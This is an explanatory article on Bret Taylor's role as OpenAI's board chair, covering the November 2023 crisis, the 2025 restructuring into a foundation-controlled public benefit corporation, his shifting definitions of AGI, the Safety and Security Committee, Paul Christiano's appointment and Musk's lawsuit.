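# Bret Taylor on AGI, OpenAI's Mission and Safety

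## Who Bret Taylor is and what he chairs

Bret Taylor is an American software engineer and executive who has chaired the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since November 2023. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has this mission and controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. Taylor chairs both boards. He also runs Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents to businesses. His views matter because the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and oversees its safety decisions. The board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive just before Taylor joined.

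Taylor made his name at Google, where he co-created Google Maps. Facebook bought his first start-up, FriendFeed, and he became Facebook's chief technology officer. Salesforce, the business-software company, bought his second, Quip. At Salesforce, he led the $28 billion purchase of the messaging company Slack and rose to co-chief executive, according to the biography published with *Your business can’t wait until AI is perfect*, a Masters of Scale interview by the investor Reid Hoffman. He also chaired Twitter's board in 2022 and ran the contentious negotiations with Elon Musk over the company's sale (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*).

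He launched Sierra in February 2024 with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, and $110 million from the venture firms Sequoia and Benchmark. Two years later he said its annual recurring revenue was about $165 million. Sierra is an OpenAI customer, and Taylor promised at the launch to recuse himself wherever his two roles might overlap.

### The crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, quit in response. Late on Sunday, Microsoft, whose promised investment in OpenAI came to $13 billion, said it was hiring both men to run an AI research team of its own. On Monday, 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had reportedly been central to the dismissal, publicly recanted. Early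 on Wednesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, as Gordon reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The agreement included a new board of three: Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and the only director remaining from the old board.

The account of how Taylor got involved comes from Taylor himself. He told Hoffman on Masters of Scale that both the outgoing board and Altman called him, and that few people had the trust of both. He gave the same account about eighteen months later on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. When Collison teased him about bringing drama to every board he joined, Taylor replied that he had arrived after the drama, as the mediator. He also said he had agreed to take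 the chair temporarily, though he still holds it three years later.

Taylor has given two reasons for saying yes when he was already well into starting Sierra. In February 2024 he told Robison that he had been anxious that weekend "that the mission was at risk". Six months later he spoke to Hoffman more about the organisation. He said that he thought it important that OpenAI exist, that its image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT had affected him strongly, and that for a while he was "pretty concerned it might all fall apart".

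The two reasons are close but not identical. If the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, much of the research would presumably have continued, but it would no longer have been tied to a nonprofit with a legal duty to humanity at large. On this point, Taylor's fear for the mission makes sense. It doesn't settle who was right that weekend, because the directors who dismissed Altman owed the same duty to that mission.

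Only three directors were left, so the board had to be rebuilt almost from nothing. Taylor told Collison that he and the other two worked out together what it should look like. They wanted people who could represent the nonprofit, safety, the economic effects of AI and the financing of very large infrastructure. By late 2024 the board included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, for cybersecurity; Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, for AI safety; and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation, for her experience of distributing benefits. Taylor named all three in Masters of Scale's *How agentic AI will save customer service*, an interview by the AI entrepreneur Rana el Kaliouby.

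### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. The 2020 version of its certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicates its property to the mission and rules out private gain. In 2019, OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research and products. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board fully controlled how it was run.

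In December 2024, a year into Taylor's chairmanship, OpenAI proposed to loosen that control. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against the plan, described its terms in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and turn to charitable work in "health care, education, and science". Whitmer pointed out that this list mentioned neither AI safety nor the mission.

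Taylor announced the reversal on 5 May 2025, in a signed note that OpenAI (2025) published above a letter from Altman to employees. The for-profit would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and own a large stake. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted a new structure because making its services broadly available would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps eventually trillions. He added that the capped-profit arrangement, which ordinary stock would replace, suited a world with one dominant AGI project better than one with several.

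In September, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and Taylor (2025) announced it in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission. Taylor also announced that the Foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning practical technical work to limit AI's risks and maximize its benefits.

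At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at roughly $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. These figures come from OpenAI's *Our structure*.

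### Who appoints whom

The Foundation owns about a quarter of the Group but controls it through special voting rights that only the Foundation holds. It appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace any of them at any time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, noted that a two-thirds majority of the other investors can also remove a Group director, though only the Foundation can fill the seat.

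In practice the two boards have mostly the same members. In June 2026 the Foundation's board had eight: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Seven of them also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, Kolter, attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees safety and security decisions. OpenAI says one reason for the overlap is to avoid "fragmented governance".

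Three people have joined since. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI added two bankers to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) read the choice as preparation for a stock-market listing that could come in 2027. On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, until 2021. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the Group's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement.

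If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine, all of whom also sit on the Foundation's board. Most of the Foundation's directors therefore oversee a company board on which they also sit.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because OpenAI was a charity. Whitmer explained that Delaware's attorney general polices the fiduciary duty of a charity's directors, that is, their legal duty to act with care and loyalty for its purpose. Had the business been split from the charity, as the December 2024 plan proposed, both offices would have lost most of their hold over the business. Instead they extracted some 20 requirements, by 80,000 Hours' count, which a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of non-objection from Delaware set down. The main ones, on Whitmer's reading, are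 these:

- The PBC's certificate of incorporation must contain the mission, and on safety and security the mission takes precedence over profit.
- The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation and can halt the release of a model.
- The Foundation chooses the PBC's directors, and a second Foundation director must stay off the PBC's board.
- The attorneys general meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and get 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight.
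- OpenAI's charter stays in force, including its promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

OpenAI had promised to have that second director in place within a year of the restructuring. It appears to have kept that promise by appointing Christiano seven weeks before the deadline.

Whitmer opposed the original plan, so his summary needs a check from the other side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, provided a partial one in the week of the restructuring. At an event hosted by OpenAI (2025), he said the regulators' feedback had mainly concerned keeping nonprofit governance and making it independent enough, and he gave Kolter's Foundation-only seat as one result.

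Taylor and Whitmer disagree about how much control the nonprofit kept. Taylor wrote that it "remains in control". Whitmer agreed that it has far more control than it would have had under the December 2024 plan, but said it has less than before. Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board could direct any decision in the business. It can now directly control decisions on safety and security, through the SSC, but can influence other decisions only by choosing the business's directors.

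Whitmer objected more to another change. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its access through 2032, including to models that an independent panel has verified as AGI, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025). "Remains in control" is accurate about the power to appoint directors but leaves out much of the settlement.

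### Taylor's statements and what they can bear

Taylor's public record consists of interviews, official statements and one round of sworn testimony. Both transcripts on the Masters of Scale site lack a broadcast date, but podcast directories date Hoffman's interview, Masters of Scale's *OpenAI’s Bret Taylor*, to 8 August 2024 and el Kaliouby's, Pioneers of AI's *How agentic AI will save customer service, with Bret Taylor* (2024), to 20 November 2024. The November date fits el Kaliouby's mention of Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize, which was announced the month before. The Cheeky Pint transcript is also undated, but February 2026 is a good guess, because Taylor discusses how far coding agents had come in the four months since October and gives his predictions for 2026. Two more long interviews are from 2025: Farnam Street's *Bret Taylor*, an episode of The Knowledge Project, and The Verge's *Why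 the AI bubble feels like the dotcom boom*, an episode of Decoder.

| Date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Interview with Robison for Fortune | Press interview |
| 8 August 2024 | Interview with Hoffman, Masters of Scale | Podcast |
| 20 November 2024 | Interview with el Kaliouby, Pioneers of AI | Podcast |
| April 2025 | The Knowledge Project, Farnam Street | Podcast |
| 5 May 2025 | Note on keeping nonprofit control, OpenAI | Official statement |
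| September 2025 | Decoder, The Verge | Podcast |
| 11 September 2025 | Statement on the nonprofit's stake, Taylor | Official statement |
| 28 October 2025 | Announcement of the restructuring, Taylor | Official statement |
| About February 2026 | Interview with Collison, Cheeky Pint | Podcast |
| May 2026 | Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI | Sworn testimony |

The podcasts are the best source for how Taylor reasons, because he talks at length and returns to the same ideas over two years. They are weaker on what happened inside OpenAI. By early 2026, for example, he was no longer sure whether the first call had come on the Friday or the Saturday.

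His hosts also tend to be friendly. Hoffman told his listeners that he is an investor in Sierra and a longtime friend of Taylor's, and he had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. El Kaliouby raised Hinton's concern that OpenAI cared more about profit than safety, but she didn't challenge Taylor's answer. She next asked about the executives who had recently left OpenAI, and called it "pretty awesome" that they might be starting their own companies.

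The official statements are firmer evidence of what OpenAI has publicly committed to and when, but they are selective. For example, Taylor's October 2025 announcement mentions "several changes" that resulted from the talks with the attorneys general but doesn't list them.

Taylor's May 2026 testimony deserves the most weight on questions of fact, because he gave it under oath and the other side had good reason to look for mistakes. However, he was chairing the organisation that Musk was suing, and he was answering questions chosen by lawyers.

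## What Taylor means by AGI and by benefiting humanity

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and interviewers have pressed Taylor on what both "AGI" and "benefit" mean. His definition of AGI has changed, and he says it may change again, but his interpretation of "benefit" has stayed much the same since 2024, largely because it is broad enough to cover almost anything good.

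### How he defines AGI

On the podcast The Knowledge Project in April 2025, Taylor defined AGI as a system that can do any task a person can do at a computer, as well as that person or better. Farnam Street, the podcast's producer, lists this among the episode's main points. According to an automatic transcript by the note-taking app Coconote, he called the definition reasonable but doubted it was precise.

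Five months later, Taylor gave a slightly different definition on Decoder, The Verge's podcast. In *Sierra CEO Bret Taylor*, Heath told him that no one seems to know what AGI means, but that his view matters because he is OpenAI's chairman. Taylor defined it as AI at or above human intelligence in almost all domains, counting only "digital technology and ideas".

This version is easier to meet in one way, since "almost all domains" replaces "any task". But it is also harder, because Taylor's examples on Decoder were new mathematics and new therapies, which very few people can produce, while most of what people do at a computer is routine.

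He also told Heath that AI had already met the standard he and almost anyone else would have set for AGI three years earlier. His example was the Turing test, which he had learned as holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human one. AI passed that years ago, he said, and "we just keep on moving the goalposts". His earlier standard was an outsider's, though, since by his own account he couldn't have said what a large language model was shortly before ChatGPT came out.

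Changing the definition of AGI as AI improves is defensible. If a system passes a test and still can't do most jobs, the test was measuring the wrong thing. But when Taylor spoke, the definition affected when Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology and when the charter would oblige OpenAI to help a rival. Changing the definition whenever AI meets it could delay both indefinitely.

### Why he leaves out the physical world

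Taylor's usual example is the clinical trial. An AI system might invent a new therapy, but someone still has to test it on patients and wait for the results, and a more intelligent system wouldn't shorten that wait much. If the definition of AGI required cured patients, its arrival would depend on how fast trials run. Taylor told Heath that he wanted a measure of "the intelligence part of it".

In early 2026 he used the same idea to argue that AI will change the economy unevenly. In his view, software and finance can make use of AI quickly because nearly everything in them is already digital, while a flower shop can't. On Cheeky Pint, Taylor said superintelligence would help the shop "maybe a little", since someone still has to trim the stems and arrange the bouquets. He also said AGI won't fetch you a cup of coffee without robotics.

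Fetching coffee is a weaker example than the clinical trial. A trial would delay a brilliant human scientist as much as a machine, so it is fair to leave it out of a measure of intelligence. But nearly any adult can fetch a coffee, and doing so takes perception, planning and control of a body, which many people would count as part of intelligence. Taylor's argument justifies leaving out delays that everyone faces, but not tasks that people can do and machines can't. His AGI is therefore much narrower than "AI that can do what people do", and a company could announce that it had built it while most manual work carried on as before.

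### Generalization and superintelligence

Taylor considers generality as important to AGI as the level of ability. In April 2025 he said one of the most important questions was whether a system can become more competent than a trained person in a domain nobody trained it for. Without that ability, developers would have to teach a system each new task separately, and it would never be able to do "any task".

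Taylor acknowledged that this is unsettled. Some researchers had told him that mathematics is the basis of reasoning, so a model that is very good at it will be good at much else. Others doubted that the skill would carry over to, say, biology. Taylor leaned towards the first view, provided that the mathematical ability was a by-product of the model's general training. Success by a model trained specifically for the Math Olympiad would be much weaker evidence of broader ability.

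Taylor also thinks progress will continue because AI's three main inputs, data, computing power and algorithms, are very unlikely to all get stuck at once, even though experts in each can usually see a plateau coming. This argument would be more convincing if the three didn't all depend on investors' money. Taylor himself told Heath that AI is in a bubble in which many people will lose a lot of money, and a crash could slow all three inputs together.

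Taylor told Heath that superintelligence "literally just means that it is more intelligent than humans". When Heath suggested that the industry had recently come to favor the word as a way of saying it had already achieved AGI, Taylor laughed and called it a rebrand. He still thought the term was useful for safety, because people will need technology to monitor systems they can't follow themselves. He also said that parts of OpenAI's models were already superintelligent, though many parts weren't.

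That blurs the distinction between the two terms, because his AGI may also exceed human intelligence. His definition also sets a single threshold and doesn't specify how far above human intelligence is too far, while OpenAI's leaders have since started to talk about degrees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

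### The definition against the events of 2026

On Decoder, Taylor named three things AI couldn't do yet but would have to do on the way to AGI: develop new AI research, find new drug therapies and prove some of the world's unproven mathematics. He had been impressed by a thread from OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck about a model that took a fairly novel approach to a problem in a mathematics paper, though he admitted he didn't understand the mathematics.

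The mathematics item was met first, and quickly. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder, a news site unrelated to the podcast, reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one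 in eleven.

The criterion of new AI research is partly met, and how far depends on what Taylor meant. In April 2025 he said that AI was improving itself "by some definition", since engineers were using coding agents to build it. By September 2026 OpenAI was also using AI to help design its own chip, but AI research was not yet fully automated. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and gave his own range as several months to several years.

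Drug therapy is the item with the least evidence of progress. In his March 2026 letter for the OpenAI Foundation, Taylor describes what AI "could" do for Alzheimer's disease and says the work is just beginning. Slow trials don't entirely excuse the limited progress, because by his own reasoning a newly discovered therapy should count before its trials end.

He also made one dated forecast, telling Heath that he was looking forward to "the first true scientific breakthrough to come from an AGI" and thought it would happen in the next couple of years, though he added that OpenAI's researchers would know better. The unit distance result came eight months later. If mathematics counts as science, the breakthrough arrived well ahead of his deadline. But it is hard to judge whether it came "from an AGI", because Taylor hasn't said whether he considers the model that produced it to be one.

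In early 2026 Taylor seems to have gone further. According to *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents, outcome-based pricing*, Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the Cheeky Pint episode, he predicted that the year would bring scientific breakthroughs and that they would reach the mainstream, much as Garry Kasparov's chess match against Deep Blue did. The breakthroughs came, but it is harder to judge how many people outside mathematics noticed.

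Some of his colleagues now talk as if AGI is here. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief futurist argued that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee (2026), in *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). A month later, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman declared that the "AGI era" had arrived (Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He was more cautious in a Stratechery interview. According to a summary by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, he said that the last model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

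Brockman said in that interview that, until recently, an AI system could use a program only if someone had built a connector to it. Astra can operate almost any software through the same screen that a person uses. That opens up to AI most of the tasks "at a computer" in Taylor's April 2025 definition. It doesn't show that AI does them as well as a person, and Brockman said that companies still need guardrails and ways to supervise it.

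Taylor doesn't appear to have joined his colleagues. "We're not there yet," he told Heath in September 2025, and there is no sign that he has publicly taken it back. He made the news in July 2026 for predicting that businesses would soon stop watching the cost of each AI query and pay for results (Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). He could reasonably still think AGI hasn't arrived, because AI has progressed very fast in mathematics but his definition covers "almost all domains."

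### What "benefits all of humanity" covers

Taylor told Hoffman in August 2024 that the hard part about a mission is that "it can be sort of an inkblot test". He said some people think OpenAI's mission is about access, and ask how a person with the cheapest smartphone, in a place with very poor internet, will be able to use AI. Others think it is about safety, and have the Terminator films in mind. He told Masters of Scale that everyone involved had the best intentions and that "not everyone agrees about everything".

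In April 2025, Taylor said on The Knowledge Project that safety is the most important part of OpenAI's mission, because the company couldn't credibly claim to have achieved the mission if it built something unsafe. But he didn't think safety was enough. He compared the mission to medicine, where a doctor must first do no harm but should also cure people. The benefits he had in mind included wide access to AGI and cheaper health care, education and expertise, and he wanted to weigh them against harms such as lost jobs.

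Taylor's examples of the benefit tend to be uses of ChatGPT. He used it to help his daughter understand Shakespeare, and he puts his lab results into it before he talks to his doctor. Brockman said in September 2026 that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week and that 300 million people a week ask it about health. These figures are good evidence of access, but they don't show much about whether the answers helped people. ChatGPT is also OpenAI's best-known product, so these examples and figures don't distinguish serving the mission from winning customers.

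The Foundation's spending is a separate route to the same end. On 24 March 2026, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote that the mission has two dimensions: using AI to solve hard problems, and preparing society for the new problems that AI brings. He said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four areas:

- **Life sciences and curing diseases.** The first projects are on Alzheimer's, open health data and deadly diseases that get too little funding. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, runs this programme.
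- **AI resilience.** This covers AI's effects on children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models, including independent testing and industry standards. Its head is Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.
- **Jobs and economic impact.** The Foundation was still consulting economists, unions and small businesses, and hadn't announced any projects.
- **Community programmes.** These continue an existing fund for local organisations that help people understand and use AI.

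The $1 billion includes the first instalments of the $25 billion that Taylor promised in October for diseases and resilience. At $1 billion a year, the promise would take 25 years to fulfil even if all the money went to those two causes, though Taylor described the year as a ramp-up. The $1 billion is also less than 1% of what the Foundation's stake was worth at the restructuring. The letter doesn't divide the sum between the four areas, so outsiders can't tell how much is for making AI models safer, which is one of three topics in one of the areas.

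### Whether the mission rules anything out

A mission this broad can justify almost any decision. OpenAI could present both its December 2024 restructuring plan and the reversal five months later as serving the same mission to benefit humanity.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a related point in his 2025 piece *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He listed motives that people had attached to OpenAI over the years, including safety, the good of humanity and openness, and told Altman that its stance on some of them had obviously shifted.

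Taylor partly concedes the objection, since people see what they like in an inkblot. His comparison with doctors is the best reply he has given. It works well against anyone who wants a mission of safety alone, because a laboratory could fulfil that mission by building nothing. It helps less with real decisions, because doctors accept some risk of harm for a good chance of a cure, and the hard part is deciding how much risk to accept. The board can't use "first do no harm" to decide whether to release a model that is useful to millions of people and somewhat dangerous.

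Critics have also noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. In its tax return for 2024, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Taylor was already using the shorter wording with Hoffman in August 2024, and it had been OpenAI's usual public version for years, so the change is less sudden than it looks. He doesn't appear to have answered the criticism directly, but his comments from April 2025 apply to it. He said that the mission "isn't only about safety", which he believed was intentional, and that safety is a prerequisite for the rest. The restructuring terms also give the mission priority over profit on safety and security, which binds OpenAI more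 firmly than a word in a tax return. Still, the new sentence no longer states that safety is part of the mission, so readers have to rely on Taylor's word for it.

OpenAI dropped the clause about financial return at the same time, and Taylor doesn't read that one back into the mission. Keeping it would have been odd, since by the time OpenAI filed its 2024 tax return, it was courting investors who would want a profit.

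## What the board owes the mission and what the chair does

Taylor's reading of the mission matters legally because a charity's directors must serve its purpose. He told Hoffman on Masters of Scale in August 2024 that when he was deciding whether to join the board, he joked to his lawyer, "so I'm a fiduciary to humanity?" The lawyer laughed and said he kind of would be.

### A fiduciary to humanity

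The joke is close to the law. Directors of any corporation owe it a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put its interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, those interests are in practice the financial interests of shareholders, who can vote the directors out or sue them. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe these duties to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. This part of his testimony is standard law, though Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour.

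The board is meant to serve humanity, but humanity can't vote or sue, and people don't agree about what would benefit them, as Taylor concedes in his inkblot remark. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can step in on humanity's behalf, but unless they do, the directors decide what its interests are.

Taylor made a stronger claim in November 2024, when he told el Kaliouby in the second of the two Masters of Scale interviews that because OpenAI is a nonprofit, it is "driven by its mission exclusively". When she asked how he balanced profit and purpose, he said that for him it wasn't really a question. He was right about the nonprofit's legal duty, but the nonprofit already controlled a business whose investors expected a return, and a month later OpenAI proposed to loosen that control.

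In May 2026, Taylor told the jury that OpenAI was "decidedly not profitable", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Being unprofitable doesn't show that the mission comes first, since fast-growing companies often lose money for years in the hope of larger profits later.

### Where only the mission counts

Since the restructuring in October 2025, Taylor has had two sets of duties. As a director of the Foundation, his duty is still solely to the mission. As a director of OpenAI Group, he must weigh the mission alongside shareholders' returns, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. On safety and security, however, the Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose signatories include Whitmer, considers this the most important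 concession the attorneys general won.

Suppose a new model has a gap in its safeguards, and closing the gap would delay the release and cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales. The rule bars the Group's directors from considering those lost sales when they decide whether to close the gap, but it lets them consider sales when they set the model's price. Advertising, fundraising, acquisitions and the timing of a stock-market listing also seem to fall outside the rule, at least where they don't affect safety.

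Some of these decisions matter a great deal to the mission. In terms of Taylor's comparison with doctors, the rule protects the duty to do no harm. But whenever the Group's board makes the decision, it has to weigh financial returns against the duty to cure people, which for OpenAI includes cheap and wide access to AI.

OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell what it covers. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. How much computing power to give safety research is also hard to classify, because it is both a budget decision and a safety decision. A narrow interpretation could weaken the rule considerably without any amendment.

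### Recruiting directors and hearing critics

On 30 November 2023, Taylor (2023) listed the new board's tasks on Twitter: stabilise the company, build a qualified and diverse board, and improve governance. He said he intended to step away once these were done.

Taylor describes recruiting in more detail than any other part of the job. He told el Kaliouby that he starts from the kinds of expertise needed to work out what it means for AGI to benefit humanity. He named Summers for economics, Nakasone for security, Kolter for AI safety and Desmond-Hellmann for philanthropy.

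Trial evidence shows that recruitment began less methodically. On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft executives to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky, and Altman asked whether they could live with it. According to GeekWire, which reported the texts, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested Desmond-Hellmann and opposed two candidates with ties to Microsoft's AI competitors.

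Altman testified that he would return only if the old board left and the new one "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). So one of the two sides Taylor was mediating between had also proposed him for the board. Altman answered, in WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, that the board that fired him had itself appointed the new members. That is true, but most of the staff were threatening to leave, so the old directors could hardly refuse.

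The new board gained expertise in AI safety when Kolter joined in August 2024, about nine months after the crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

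Summers, the board's economist, resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. Taylor had wanted an economist on the board to help understand how AGI will affect the economy. The two bankers who joined in July 2026 know a lot about finance, but running a bank is a different kind of experience.

Taylor also sees listening to critics as part of a director's job. He told el Kaliouby that people disagree substantively about how to develop AGI responsibly, that some of OpenAI's decisions might be wrong, and that he welcomed feedback from experts like Hinton. Criticism has sometimes changed what the board did, as when it reversed course on nonprofit control in May 2025.

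Taylor appears to leave daily operations to management. When el Kaliouby said that the chair doesn't make operational decisions, he didn't correct her. Schizer made the same distinction for nonprofits in general, saying that the board oversees the officers and that one of its most important jobs is to choose the chief executive and judge their work.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Taylor and Altman among its members. In August, Taylor described it to Hoffman as a mix of directors and managers who oversaw safety decisions about the models. He said he would be disappointed if the committee didn't evolve as models advanced. It already had a plain flaw, since Altman, the chief executive, was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September, OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee under Kolter, without Altman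 or Taylor.

Under the 2025 agreements, the SSC reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and releases models. It also has a contractual right to approve the Group's actions in that area, and can require changes or halt a release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information before the final review had caused delays in many other cases, and he reported no pushback from the company.

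Kolter also told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not "prioritized profit over safety", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. His testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers, because he gave it under oath. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks for little.

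The SSC's resources are another weak point. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He said the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

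The campaign objected that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. In Taylor's defence, the question was about research staff, and most of the research does happen in the company, where Kolter said about 200 people work on safety. Still, it was odd for the chair of both boards to leave out oversight, which is the main reason for the nonprofit to control an AI company rather than just own shares in one.

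### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 addressed part of this criticism. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI, and has evaluated AI models for the US government. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor praised his work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions" and said Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight and the SSC's work.

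Christiano's own statement, published the same day, was much more pessimistic. He wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stressed these were rough personal estimates. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

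The two statements don't conflict, because Taylor was praising Christiano, while Christiano was describing the danger. The Foundation's announcement also acknowledges that Christiano takes catastrophic risk seriously and has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But Taylor doesn't say in his quote whether he thinks OpenAI is on track, the subject on which Christiano was bluntest.

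Appointing someone who says this in public is stronger evidence that Taylor listens to critics than anything he said about Hinton. It also gives the SSC a second specialist in AI safety. Christiano's influence is limited, though, because he has no vote on the Group's board. The government also loses some of his help. He still advises its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will now recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI.

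### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman, Brockman and the organisation of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. Taylor testified on 11 and 12 May 2026 as the first defence witness. The trial also covered the 2023 crisis at length.

Taylor had most to say about the February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI, which a consortium led by Musk's company xAI made six months after Musk sued. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* put the offer at $97 billion. Taylor said the offer surprised him because a group of for-profit investors wanted to acquire the nonprofit whose purpose the lawsuit was supposed to protect (Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He said the board turned it down because it didn't think one person should control the mission.

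Taylor had dealt with Musk as a buyer before, at Twitter in 2022, and the comparison shows how much a board's duty matters. Twitter's board answered to shareholders, so it mainly had to decide whether the price was good enough. OpenAI's board could refuse because of who would be in charge. Refusing didn't mean giving up much money, however, since eight months later the Foundation's stake alone was worth more than the whole offer.

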